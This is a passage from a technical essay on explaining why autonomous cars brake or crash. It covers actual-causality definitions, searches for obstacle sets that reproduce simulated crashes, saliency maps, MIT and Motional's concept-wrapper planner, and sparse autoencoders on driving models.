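The computer scientists Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, deal with these cases by describing an event as a set of variables linked by equations. For the bottle, each variable is either true or false:

Suzy's rock hits = Suzy throws

Billy's rock hits = Billy throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit

Bottle shatters = Suzy's rock hits or Billy's rock hits

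Anyone using the model can set a variable to a chosen value, overriding its equation, and calculate what follows. Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause has gone through several versions. In the simplest, from 2015, a factor or group of factors is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The factor and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing the factor would have prevented the outcome, if certain other variables (possibly none) had stayed frozen at the values they actually had.
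3. No smaller part of the factor meets the first two conditions.

In the story, Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. If that fact is held fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. If Billy doesn't throw, Suzy's rock hits anyway, whichever other facts are held fixed, so his throw isn't a cause. The third condition keeps irrelevant events out of a cause. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, dropping a cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

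In the earlier versions, the test can include things that didn't happen, such as the second arsonist keeping his match. The fire then depends on the first match, and by the same reasoning each match is a cause. The 2015 version allows only actual values, so the two matches together are the cause and each is part of it. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is right, only that it is useful.

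The answer also depends on which variables are in the model. If the model of the bottle leaves out whose rock hit, the definition can't distinguish the two children. Halpern and Pearl compare this with a court case about which of two people fired the fatal shot, where the evidence might be the side on which the bullet entered. In a car, the corresponding evidence is a record of which system sent the braking command. Without that record, an investigator knows only that the brakes came on. If the record shows that the backup sent nothing, she can hold that fact fixed, take away the planner's command, and conclude that the planner stopped the car.

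A cause may be a poor explanation by itself. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match in a forest, and both matches are needed to burn it down. Each match is a cause of the fire, but the second part of *Causes and Explanations* says the explanation is both arsonists together, because naming one would lead people to look for the other.

#### Degrees of responsibility

Causes also differ in how much depended on them. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a cause's degree of responsibility as

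1/(N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause alone. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of her six voters has a responsibility of 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. If she wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

Responsibility here is a causal measure, not a moral one. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose treatment kills a patient. The treatment may have a responsibility of 1 for the death, but if the doctor didn't know that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure, perhaps nobody should blame him. A parked van can have a responsibility of 1 for a crash in the same sense.

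### Finding the obstacles that caused a crash

In June 2026, researchers at King's College London and Rice University used these ideas to explain crashes by a simulated car with a trained controller. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for any cyber-physical system, meaning a machine that software controls, such as a car or a robot. In the paper's example, the car drives on a winding track with round obstacles, and a neural network uses lidar images of the nearby track to control its acceleration and steering. The method treats this network as a black box, running it on altered tracks without examining its weights.

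Each obstacle has a switch, called a mask. A mask of 1 keeps the obstacle where it was during the crash, and a mask of 0 replaces it with a neutral value, which on the track means removing it. Researchers first developed the technique for image classifiers, where the neutral value is a black pixel. To test a set of obstacles, the program removes all the others and reruns the simulation. The set is a sufficient explanation if the car crashes in the same way as before and no smaller subset of it causes the same crash.

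The phrase "in the same way" needs a definition. If any crash counted, the program might classify an obstacle as irrelevant because the car hit a different one after the first was removed. If the car's whole path had to match, no altered scene would count, because even a tiny change can shift the path slightly. The team instead counts crashes as the same if the car hits the same obstacle. By a similar standard, the Uber car's crash in Tempe would still have been the same crash at a lower impact speed. An investigator studying a braking decision might count two runs as the same if the car starts to brake within half a second of the original time.

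The method also excludes obstacles that the car's sensors hadn't detected by the time of the crash, since they could not have affected its steering. A track can't have a neutral width, so the method keeps the track's width and curve fixed, and both are an unstated part of every explanation. The method can therefore show that two obstacles were enough to cause a crash on this track, but not that the track was too narrow.

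#### A track with three obstacles

Suppose a track has three obstacles. A and B are both on the left, but B is so close to the edge that the car can pass it without steering. C is further ahead on the right. The car steers right to avoid A and hits C. These are the results for every combination:

| Obstacles on the track | Does the car hit C? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| A | No |
| B | No |
| C | No |
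| A and B | No |
| A and C | Yes |
| B and C | No |
| A, B and C | Yes |

A and C together reproduce the crash, but neither does so alone. A, B and C together also reproduce it, but that set isn't minimal because A and C are enough without B. The explanation is therefore {A, C}.

The responsibility scores come from the opposite test, in which the program removes obstacles from the full scene. A set of obstacles is minimal if removing all of it prevents the crash but removing only part of it does not. An obstacle's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal set that includes it. Removing either A or C alone prevents the crash, so each scores 1. B scores 0 because no minimal set includes it.

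#### Exhaustive and guided search

Three obstacles have only eight combinations, so a program can try them all. Each extra obstacle doubles the number, and with 15 there are 32,768. Elimelech and colleagues therefore compared this exhaustive search with a guided one, which works as follows:

1. Remove random groups of obstacles from the original scene, perhaps 200 times, and note which removals prevent the crash.
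2. Discard any group that contains a smaller successful group, and use the remaining ones to estimate each obstacle's responsibility.
3. Starting with none of the detected obstacles, put them back in order of responsibility until the original crash happens again.
4. Trim the result by testing every smaller set within it.

They tested both searches on 32 simulated crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The guided search used 200 random removals. The figures below are medians.

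| Obstacles | Smallest explanation | Runs, exhaustive search | Runs, guided search | Size of guided result before trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 237 | 5 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 342 | 6 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 335 | 7 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 399 | 7.5 |

Two or three obstacles were typically enough to reproduce a crash, even on a track with 15. The exhaustive search needed far fewer than 32,768 runs because the cars had usually crashed before detecting every obstacle.

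The guided search is slower on simple tracks, where the 200 preliminary runs alone take longer than an exhaustive search. It saves time from 12 obstacles upwards, but only with enough preliminary runs. With 100 instead of 200, it needed 1,261 runs for 15 obstacles, more than the exhaustive search. Skipping step 4 kept the total to about 207 runs, but more than half of the obstacles in a typical result were unnecessary. After trimming, the guided search found an explanation of the smallest possible size in every case, although it isn't guaranteed to do so. With only eight crashes per row, the exact figures could easily change in a larger test.

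### How far an obstacle would have to move

Removing an obstacle is a drastic change, and scores that depend on removal can be too coarse to be useful. In October 2026, Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, extended the method so that obstacles can also move. An obstacle's score is now

1/(1 + d)

where d is the size of the smallest change that involves this obstacle and avoids the crash. If a slight shift is enough, the score is close to 1.

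In one crash, obstacles 7, 8 and 9 form the only sufficient explanation. Removing any one of obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9 avoids the crash, so all five score 1 under the old method. After 200 random changes of position, the new scores are 0.36 for obstacle 0, 0.38 for 5, 0.55 for 7, 0.90 for 8 and 0.66 for 9. Obstacle 8 scores highest because a tiny shift in its position would have avoided the crash. Obstacle 0 would have needed a shift about sixteen times as large.

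This example also shows that "sufficient" has a narrow meaning here. Obstacles 7, 8 and 9 are sufficient for the crash when they are the only obstacles on the track. If only obstacle 0 is removed, those three are still there, but the original crash doesn't happen. Adding or removing other obstacles can put the car on a safer path, so an engineer who wants to use an explanation to predict further crashes has to run each new scene.

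The team tested the extension in two driving simulators, with 10 to 14 obstacles and 100 crashes for each type of track. Ranking obstacles by the new scores led to an explanation in fewer runs than the old ranking. When a crash had several explanations, the new ranking also tended to put the obstacles involved nearer the top. It beat the old ranking on a measure of how early complete explanations appear in 74 of 75 combinations of track and obstacle count, and tied in the other.

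The researchers measured distance in two ways, both based on the positions of the obstacles. A street scene has other features too, and they share no common unit. Someone would have to decide whether moving a cyclist by one metre is a larger change than changing her jacket from yellow to dark, and the ranking could depend on that decision.

### Several explanations of the same crash

If B in the three-obstacle example stood further from the edge, the car would have to steer right to avoid it too. Then two sets of the same size, {A, C} and {B, C}, would each reproduce the crash. A program that stops at the first explanation it finds might report only {A, C}. An engineer who then removed A would see the car hit C again, this time because of B. Like the two arsonists, A and B would each have a responsibility of ½.

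A second paper from October, *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026), addresses this problem. It defines a necessary explanation as a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the full scene prevents the original crash. In its main example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are sufficient to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone does not prevent the crash, but removing 1 and 3 together does. That pair is therefore a necessary explanation, although it could not reproduce the crash by itself.

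Engineers can use a sufficient explanation to reproduce a crash, which helps when they have only one example of a rare failure. A necessary explanation identifies what to change to avoid the crash, so it comes closer to answering why the car crashed rather than passing safely. But the definition only requires that the car no longer fail in the same way. The car could still hit a different obstacle, so engineers have to check that the altered scene is safe.

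In their experiments, the team didn't allow the search to remove the obstacle that the car hit, because that would always be a trivial answer. With 15 to 19 obstacles, a guided search needed fewer runs than an exhaustive one on every track, but the benefit varied greatly. The guided search reduced the average from 264 runs to 60 on one wide track with 18 obstacles, but only from 340 to 324 on a curved road with 19 obstacles in the more realistic simulator.

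A necessary explanation can also be ambiguous, because a crash may have several. In the altered three-obstacle example, removing A and B prevents the crash, and so does removing C. Someone still has to choose between these explanations, and might choose A and B because C is a wall that nobody can move. An honest crash report would list all the minimal sets found, or at least mention that there were others.

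### Taking a cyclist out of a street scene

On a simulated track, removing an obstacle leaves ordinary empty track. It is much less clear what should replace a cyclist in a camera image. The network might respond to a black patch in her shape as it would to a hole in the road or a dark vehicle. Filling the gap with the background is better, but whoever edits the image has to know what was behind her and remove her shadow and reflections too. They must also change the lidar data to match, replacing the bicycle's echoes with echoes from the road surface.

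Some features have no natural neutral value. Setting another car's speed to zero produces a stationary car, which may be more dangerous than a moving one. A red traffic light can be changed to green or switched off, but a driver should treat an unlit signal with caution, so that isn't neutral either. If a car stops braking when the light turns green but continues to brake when it is off, the two tests support different statements about the red light, because the value chosen as neutral serves as the foil.

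Edited scenes can also be unlike anything in the training data. If an editor removes a bicycle but leaves the rider sitting in mid-air, the network still produces a steering and braking command, but it might be responding to the strangeness of the image and not to the missing bicycle. A similar problem arises in the story of the bottle. Showing that Suzy's throw was a cause under the 2015 definition involves a situation in which she doesn't throw, and Billy throws with perfect aim but doesn't hit the bottle. Chockler and Halpern give this as an example of a situation that people may not want to allow, because it contradicts the story. It does little harm there, since whoever wrote the equations can work out what follows from them, but a network's behaviour in an impossible scene may be no guide to its behaviour in ordinary ones.

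One remedy is to ignore imagined situations that are less normal than the real one, which Halpern discusses for other puzzles about causes. For driving, this would mean replacing the cyclist with something cameras often record, such as an empty lane or a cyclist further ahead. The simulated track largely avoids the problem because the network was meant to cope with any arrangement of obstacles.

### When an early action changes what comes later

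Unlike an image classifier's outputs, a driving system's outputs affect its later inputs. Suppose a parked van makes the car slow down slightly, and a hundred metres later the car brakes for the cyclist. In a simulation without the van, the car might reach the same spot five seconds earlier, before the cyclist has pulled out, and never brake. By the but-for test, the van is a cause of the braking. But this answer would not help an engineer who wants to know why the network braked at that moment, since the van was no longer in view.

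Halpern and Pearl discuss a similar story in which heavy rain in April prevents a forest from burning in May, and lightning then sets it on fire in June. In their model, the rain is a cause of the fire happening in June rather than May, but not of there being a fire at all. The van may likewise explain why the car met the cyclist at that spot rather than elsewhere, but not why the car brakes for cyclists.

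Elimelech and colleagues simplify this problem with a model that connects each obstacle directly to the outcome and has no separate variables for successive moments. They acknowledge that including those moments would be more accurate but would require much more computation to produce explanations. An explanation can therefore include an obstacle without showing whether it affected the car at the beginning of the run or just before the crash.

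An engineer can avoid this problem by replaying a recorded moment with one feature changed, because the car's earlier path stays the same. If the network uses several seconds of video, she has to remove the cyclist consistently from all of those frames. The replay shows only the network's next command, not whether that command would have led to a crash. To find that out, she needs a simulation in which the car moves and the cyclist can react.

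### From the simulator to the road

The King's College London and Rice experiments assume that only the scene varies. With the same obstacles, the simulated car drives the same way every time, so a single run shows whether a set of obstacles is sufficient. On a road, sensor noise, tyre grip and software timing also vary. An engineer might find that a car hits an obstacle in 95 of 100 repetitions of the full scene, and in 40 of 100 after she removes a parked van. The van clearly matters, but she can give only a probable answer to whether it caused the crash that actually happened.

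Simulated images and physics may also be wrong in ways that affect the network. A sensible first check is to reproduce the original event without changing anything. If the real car braked for a cyclist and the simulated one doesn't, altered versions of the simulation can't explain the real braking. Passing this check isn't enough, because the simulator may still be inaccurate for the altered scenes.

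Engineers can avoid some of these problems by rearranging objects such as traffic cones around a real car, but only a limited number of times. Yaacov and colleagues, in their work on necessary explanations, usually completed 400 simulated runs in less than 20 minutes. Nobody could set up 400 versions of a real street that quickly, and some would be too dangerous to try.

### How the network used the obstacles

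Even with a perfect simulator, the method would identify only which features of a scene mattered, not how the network used them. In the three-obstacle example, the network might have detected C but misjudged its distance, mistaken C for part of the track's edge, or detected C correctly but steered too late. All three faults could produce the same table of results, and therefore the same explanation, {A, C}, but each would need a different repair.

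Finer changes can narrow the possibilities. But even if replacing a cyclist's yellow jacket with a dark coat showed that the jacket mattered, the engineer still wouldn't know whether yellow helped the network detect a person or whether the network had learned to brake for anything yellow. She could test that with a yellow sign, if she thought of it, but she would only learn more about which scenes make the car brake, not how the network calculates from the image that it should brake.

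## Explanations drawn from inside the network

An engineer who has the network's weights can examine its calculations as well as rerun the car on altered scenes. Saliency maps trace a decision back to pixels in the camera image. Two newer methods describe numbers deep inside the network in terms of concepts, meaning features people can name, such as "close to cyclist".

An explanation from any of these methods should be faithful, meaning that it identifies what produced the decision. A plausible explanation isn't always faithful. For example, a heatmap that highlights a cyclist looks right even if the cyclist had no effect on the network's decision to brake.

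### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a copy of the camera image that marks the pixels with the most influence on the network's output. One common method uses backpropagation to calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the steering or braking, without changing the network's weights. Pixels with a large effect appear bright on the map.

Even in a small network, "influence" can mean different things. The braking network described earlier brakes when 2v − d is above zero, where v is the closing speed and d the gap. A small increase in v changes the result twice as much as an equal increase in d, so by this measure the speed has twice the influence. But at a gap of 18 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, v is 1 and d is 1.8. The speed adds 2 to the result and the gap subtracts 1.8, so their contributions are nearly equal. Both measures are correct, and different kinds of saliency map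 use one or the other.

In 2017, Bojarski and colleagues at Nvidia used a different technique to make saliency maps for their steering network. The network's early layers scan the image for patterns, and its final layers turn the results into a steering command. For each early layer, the program averages the outputs into one coarse picture of where the layer responded strongly. It enlarges the picture from the deepest of these layers, multiplies it by the one from the layer before, and repeats the process with the result until it reaches the original image. A pixel in the final map is bright only if every early layer responded strongly there.

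The maps highlighted lane markings, road edges and other cars, and sometimes bushes lining the road, which an engineer might not have thought to include in a written rule. To check whether these regions controlled the steering, the team cut them out of the image with a margin of 30 pixels and shifted them sideways, leaving the rest in place. The steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

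The team needed this test because the maps don't depend on the final layers. If an engineer replaced every weight in those layers with a random number, the network would steer erratically but the map would stay the same. The test shows that the highlighted regions together had a strong effect on the steering, but not that each highlighted object mattered. The margin is also so wide that the regions include a good deal of ordinary road.

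In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several popular kinds of saliency map on image classifiers by replacing the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input. A map that depends on what a network has learned should change completely. Some did, including those from plain backpropagation. Others, such as those from a variant called guided backpropagation, barely changed, because they mostly traced the edges of objects in the image. A map like that would outline a cyclist even if the network had learned nothing about cyclists.

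A map that passes this check can still be a poor explanation of a driving decision. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) point out in *Driving the Wrong Way* that saliency maps show where in the image a model responds, but not what it has learned to represent. If a map highlights a cyclist's yellow jacket, for example, the reader can't tell whether the network is responding to a person or to the colour. The maps also tend to show only the most prominent influence, although a driving decision usually has several.

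Some influences have no location in the image. Motzkus and Bernhard mention lighting and weather, and the car's own speed, which the network receives separately from the images. They also found that in one driving model, the layout of the network itself produced bright areas in the centre of the map. A false signal there is a particular problem because the road is usually in the centre of a forward-facing image.

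### The Concept-Wrapper Network

A method from MIT and the driverless-car company Motional changes the planner so that its decisions pass through named concepts. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) described the first version, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net). *Nature* published the final paper on 2 September 2026.

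The original planner receives a list of objects from the perception software, not camera images. The network's scene encoder turns this list into a set of numbers, and another part generates candidate trajectories. Another encoder combines the scene with each candidate i into a list of numbers, zᵢ. The last layer, R, converts zᵢ into a reward that measures how closely the trajectory resembles human driving, and the car follows the candidate with the highest reward. Motional trained the planner on 80 hours of expert driving with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward people seem to be pursuing from how they drive.

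CW-Net removes the last layer and puts two new ones in its place:

original planner: reward = R(zᵢ)

CW-Net: reward = R′(C(zᵢ))

C, a concept classifier, converts each candidate's zᵢ into probabilities for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". R′, a new reward layer, receives only these probabilities. The car's screen displays the probabilities for the trajectory the car chose.

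The team froze the rest of the network, so training adjusted only C and R′. Each scene in the training data had labels for the type of situation, and C learned to predict these labels. R′ learned to prefer the trajectories that the original planner would have chosen.

This design is a concept bottleneck model. Such models are meant to be easier to interpret because they predict high-level concepts as an intermediate step (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025, *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*). CW-Net adds that step to an existing planner, which avoids training a new one from scratch.

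#### Driving performance and classifier accuracy

A bottleneck could easily make a car drive worse, because the reward layer loses any information the concepts leave out. But in simulations on the nuPlan dataset, Kenny and colleagues found that CW-Net's results differed from the original planner's by less than 1 per cent on every measure.

The concept classifier did much worse. In the 2024 version, its mean accuracy on new data was 54 per cent. Its precision was 23 per cent, so if the screen reported a typical concept, such as "close to cyclist", 100 times, about 23 of those reports would be correct. Its recall was 77 per cent, so it would miss about a quarter of the real cases.

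MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that training on 130 million labelled examples lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately. This claim is more optimistic than the 2024 figures. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the *Nature* paper's supplementary results still show classification errors.

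A wrong label can still be a correct explanation. If the planner brakes because its concept classifier has falsely reported a stopped vehicle, the label "approaching stopped vehicle" misdescribes the road but may still correctly explain the braking. The safety driver has to remember that the screen shows what the planner is responding to, which may not match what is on the road.

#### Three cases on the test track

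Kenny and colleagues installed CW-Net in a real car and tested it on a closed course and a private lot, with an experienced safety driver who could see the concepts on a screen.

In one place, the car repeatedly stopped just before a pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the screen showed a high probability for "close to another vehicle", and cars were parked nearby. He moved the car further from them and switched self-driving back on. The probability fell, and the car drove off.

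This is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. Moving the car also changed its position relative to the zone and the lane, so the test did not isolate a single factor. The team also ran the test with a variant of CW-Net that calculates the concepts alongside the decision instead of feeding them into it, so the concept could closely follow the car's stopping and starting without helping to cause it.

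At another location, the car always stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped at the same place, with almost the same speeds and probabilities. The difference between the two runs measured 1.6 or less for both speeds and probabilities, compared with more than 200 for randomly chosen events.

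Removing the cone is a good test of the driver's theory, and the theory failed. But this doesn't directly test whether the concept caused the stop. The evidence for that is the architecture, in which the reward layer has no other input, and the car's general tendency to slow when the concept's probability rose above 0.5. A more direct test would be to hold the probability near zero while the car approaches the same spot and see whether it still stops.

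The label also does not explain what the planner mistook for a stopped vehicle, as Kenny and colleagues acknowledge. CW-Net can indicate that a scene resembles training scenes with stopped vehicles, but not why. Investigators of the Uber crash in Tempe had the same problem with labels such as "vehicle" and "other".

In the last case, the car approached a cyclist and reliably stopped. An observer would have concluded that the planner was responding to the cyclist, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent throughout. The driver noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds.

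A later analysis showed that he was right to be careful. The perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists and chose trajectories that would have hit her. The car's rule-based backup overrode the planner each time, so the car's behaviour was a misleading guide to the planner's.

The low reading was a useful warning, but it couldn't establish that the planner was failing to respond to cyclists. A classifier that misses a quarter of real cases may give a low reading even when the planner is responding well to a cyclist, perhaps through a different concept such as "close to another vehicle". The engineers learned what had happened by examining the planner's inputs and the trajectories it had chosen. Kenny and colleagues also suggest that the training data may have contained too few cyclists. That would need a different repair, since more recordings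 of cyclists wouldn't help a planner that can't receive information about them.

*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's own account of the work, claims that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking. The cyclist case is a counterexample. CW-Net explains only the planner's choice. With a screen that also showed which system was in control, the driver would have known at once why the car braked.

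#### What people learned from the explanations

One safety driver's reactions can't show whether the explanations help people in general, so Kenny and colleagues recreated the three cases online for 120 people. Some saw the CW-Net explanation and the others saw a generic one. Everyone then rated how far they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. Average agreement was 3.37 among those who saw the CW-Net explanation and 5.46 among those who saw the generic one, a large difference.

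The explanations persuaded people to give up a mistaken belief, but the researchers had chosen cases in which the driver's first guess was wrong and the concepts pointed to a better one. The study doesn't show how people would respond if the first guess was right and the concept on the screen was misleading, which would be fairly common at a precision of 23 per cent.

The studies in the *Nature* paper come closer to testing what a driver needs. According to The Rundown, one involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another, with 99 participants, compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The explanations improved people's predictions of what the car would do, including in surprising situations. The 99-person study used recordings from public roads, in Las Vegas according to MIT News. A person was driving the car, so the concepts weren't controlling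 its movements in them.

Whether CW-Net prevents crashes is unknown. The Rundown also reports that, on their project page, the researchers call it a proof of concept, tested with one type of planner in a limited range of situations, and say that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. A driver reading percentages isn't watching the road, and inattention by the person in the driver's seat of a test car can be fatal, as it was in Tempe.

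#### Do the concepts mean what their labels say?

MIT News and Tomov both describe the explanations as causally faithful because the planner's decision depends on the concepts. In the main version of CW-Net, the decision does depend on the probabilities assigned to the concepts. The reward layer receives only these, so any difference in reward between two trajectories must come from a difference in those probabilities.

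Even when a network's internal values determine a driving decision, the words attached to those values may not explain it correctly. Suppose a planner gives "stopped vehicle" a probability of 0.80 in one scene and 0.84 in another, and the reward layer favours braking above 0.82. Someone glancing at the screen would see a probable stopped vehicle in both scenes. If the extra 0.04 comes from a wet road, the car brakes in the second scene because the road is wet, but the reason shown on the screen is a stopped vehicle.

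Researchers call this concept leakage. A probability can take many values between 0 and 1, so it can carry information beyond what its label describes. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) shows how this happens and examines three remedies: training the concept classifier without reference to the final task, adding unlabelled units to hold the extra information, and concept whitening, which tries to keep the concepts separate from one another. None fully solves the problem.

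CW-Net's design gives a particular reason to expect leakage. Suppose the planner is choosing between braking behind a cyclist and continuing. "Close to cyclist" is true of both options because they belong to the same scene. A perfect yes-or-no classifier would give them the same concept values and therefore equal rewards, so the planner would have no basis for choosing. The reward layer can prefer braking only if the concept values differ.

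Some of that difference may be legitimate, because a car that continues will get closer to the cyclist than a car that brakes. But the labels describe types of situation, not good and bad trajectories, and the classifier often gets even the situation wrong. CW-Net nevertheless drives almost exactly as well as the original planner, so the probabilities probably carry much information about the quality of each trajectory that the labels don't describe. Engineers could measure this by rounding every probability to 0 or 1 and seeing how much worse the car drives.

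The explanations would also be more useful if they included the values for rejected trajectories. The screen shows the concepts for the trajectory the car chose, but someone who asks why it braked instead of continuing needs to compare the two. If "close to cyclist" was 70 per cent for both and "approaching stopped vehicle" was 60 per cent for one and 20 per cent for the other, the second concept is more likely to explain the decision, even though the first has the higher number.

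Whatever the concepts mean, the explanations don't show how the frozen encoders convert the object list into zᵢ. They also apply only to the planner with the new layers. A new layer now chooses the trajectory, so MIT News's statement that the method leaves the original model unaltered is true only of the frozen part. If a car with the original planner had crashed, an engineer could add CW-Net and replay the crash, but she would be studying a close imitation of the planner that drove the car.

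### Sparse autoencoders

Engineers choose a concept classifier's concepts in advance, so it can't detect any they didn't think of. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that learns, without a preset list of concepts, to split the numbers inside a trained model into separate features. People then try to work out what each feature stands for.

The method is meant for superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. In the earlier example, two units represent a bicycle as (1, 0), a wet kerb as (−0.5, 0.87) and a shop sign as (−0.5, −0.87). If the units read (0.5, 0.87), the autoencoder looks for a short list of features that add up to that reading:

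(0.5, 0.87) = 1 × bicycle + 1 × kerb + 0 × sign

Other combinations give the same total. Two bicycles, two kerbs and one sign also add up to (0.5, 0.87), because one of each adds up to zero. The autoencoder avoids such solutions because it can use only a few features at a time, which is what "sparse" means. The method works only if the simplest combination is the right one. It also can't recover information that the network has lost, as when all three objects are in view and add up to zero.

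In general, if x is the list of numbers inside the model, the autoencoder calculates a list of feature strengths z and uses a table of features D to rebuild x:

x ≈ Dz, with at most k features in z active

Training adjusts the autoencoder to make the difference between x and Dz as small as possible. Nobody tells it what a bicycle is.

Motzkus and Bernhard applied this to two end-to-end driving models, GTRS and iPAD, which score a set of possible trajectories and follow the highest-scoring one. They placed the autoencoder just before the scoring stage, where each model has combined all the information it will use, and left the models' weights unchanged.

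An autoencoder with too few features lost detail. One with 1,024 features tended to spread a single quantity, such as the car's speed, over several features, and was at greater risk of memorising individual recordings. The version chosen for GTRS has 256 features, of which up to 64 can be active at once. It reproduced 99.5 per cent of the variation in the model's numbers. But an explanation with 64 terms is still long, so in practice an engineer would look only at the strongest terms.

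#### Working out what a feature means

The autoencoder's features are numbered but have no names. To name them, Motzkus and Bernhard looked at the scenes in which each feature was most active, grouped features that tended to be active together, and traced each one back to the camera image with a kind of saliency map. They also removed inputs to see which features changed. One group responded to vehicles ahead, and its features differed in how sensitive they were to the vehicle's distance, type and colour. Motzkus and Bernhard say that naming every feature is generally not feasible, and that some may not match any clear concept.

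A feature may also be active without helping the chosen trajectory. In one scene, a feature for the yellow markings at left turns was highly active but counted against the trajectory the model selected, because the car was going straight on. An engineer who looked only at the most active features might have put this one near the top of her explanation, correctly inferring that the model had detected the markings but misjudging their effect on the decision.

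#### The rear camera

When Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear camera's images from iPAD, the features didn't change. They also found that the rear images had no measurable effect on the model's output, and they suspect the same may be true of other models trained on NAVSIM, the driving benchmark they used.

This model would choose the same trajectory whether the road behind was empty or a lorry was a few metres from its bumper. That is valuable for an engineer to know, because a car with a rear camera appears to take the traffic behind it into account, and a written specification might well list the camera as an input. The model may not use the rear camera because the benchmark penalises collisions for which the car is at fault, and a car hit from behind usually isn't.

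Anyone who can run the model can find this fault without an autoencoder, by blacking out the rear camera and checking whether the trajectory changes. The hard part is thinking of the test, but a routine that removes each input in turn would catch this kind of problem without interpreting any features.

#### A car ahead and a red light

GTRS scores each aspect of a trajectory separately, such as progress, avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights, so Motzkus and Bernhard could investigate which features affect which score. They first used a fast approximation to find the features most likely to matter. They then set each of these to its average value and measured how much every score changed.

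The features for a vehicle ahead affected all the scores. Their effect on progress makes sense, since a car can't go faster than the traffic in front of it. Their effect on the collision scores became much stronger, as it should, for trajectories that would end in a collision. But one of these features, feature 58, also affected the traffic-light score.

Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the data. When another car is close in front, there is often a junction or traffic light nearby, and the model seems to treat the car as a sign of the light. This is a learned shortcut, a pattern that works on the training data but isn't what matters. It could fail if the car ahead drives through a red light, or if the model's own car is first in the queue.

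The problem does not show up in the test scores. GTRS scored 0.999 out of 1 for obeying traffic lights, partly because a scene without a traffic light earns full marks. The shortcut may also do little harm, since the model can respond to the light itself as well as to the car. The measurement shows only that feature 58 changes the score, not that the model would run a red light because of it. Finding out would require testing the model in scenes where responding to the car ahead and obeying the light lead to different actions.

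#### Switching features off

If a feature represents an unwanted habit, an engineer can set it to zero and leave the rest of the model alone. Motzkus and Bernhard did this with three features of GTRS, numbers 59, 71 and 177. The results are averages over the benchmark, and higher is better:

| Measure | Features on | Features off |
|---|---|---|
| Combined driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
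| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |

With the features off, the car made less progress but drove more safely, and the combined score rose. No retraining was necessary.

Inserting the autoencoder lowered the combined score of GTRS from 0.524 to 0.496, a loss of about 5 per cent. The autoencoder reproduces all but 0.5 per cent of the variation in the model's numbers, but evidently some of what it misses matters for driving. An explanation in terms of its features therefore leaves out something that the original model uses. With the autoencoder in place and the three features turned off, the score was well above that of the original model.

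The improvement is not strong evidence that anyone understood the features. Motzkus and Bernhard chose feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several scores, and the other two because they were closely related to it and also affected several scores. They don't say what any of the three represents. An engineer who switches them off makes the car more cautious but can't explain, in terms of cyclists, lanes or kerbs, what was wrong with it before.

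The combined score also changes considerably for reasons unrelated to what the features mean. With no features switched off, it was 0.418 for an autoencoder of 128 features and 0.552 for one version with 1,024 features, which is higher than the original model's score. The gap between those two versions is larger than the gain of 0.096 from switching off three features. Repeatedly switching off three features at random would show how unusual such a gain is.

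To explain a single decision, an engineer can replay the moment when the car braked and switch off one feature at a time. This but-for test checks whether the car would still have braked without that feature, so it can miss a feature that has a backup. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that several features carry overlapping information about a vehicle ahead, so the car may still brake without feature 58. If the engineer switched off the whole group at once, she would learn only that the model had responded to a vehicle ahead, not which feature had made the car brake.

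## Explanations the vehicle gives in words

An engineer may be able to work with numbered features and probabilities, but a passenger would rather read a sentence, such as "slowing because a pedestrian is about to cross". Some driving models now include a language model that writes such sentences during the drive. It uses the camera images and the words so far to calculate a probability for every possible next word, picks a likely one, and repeats this until the sentence is complete. Developers train it on driving scenes paired with written reasons, adjusting the weights to make those reasons more probable.

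How much the sentence can reveal about the car's braking depends on the connection between the language model and the part that drives.

### Three ways to connect words and driving

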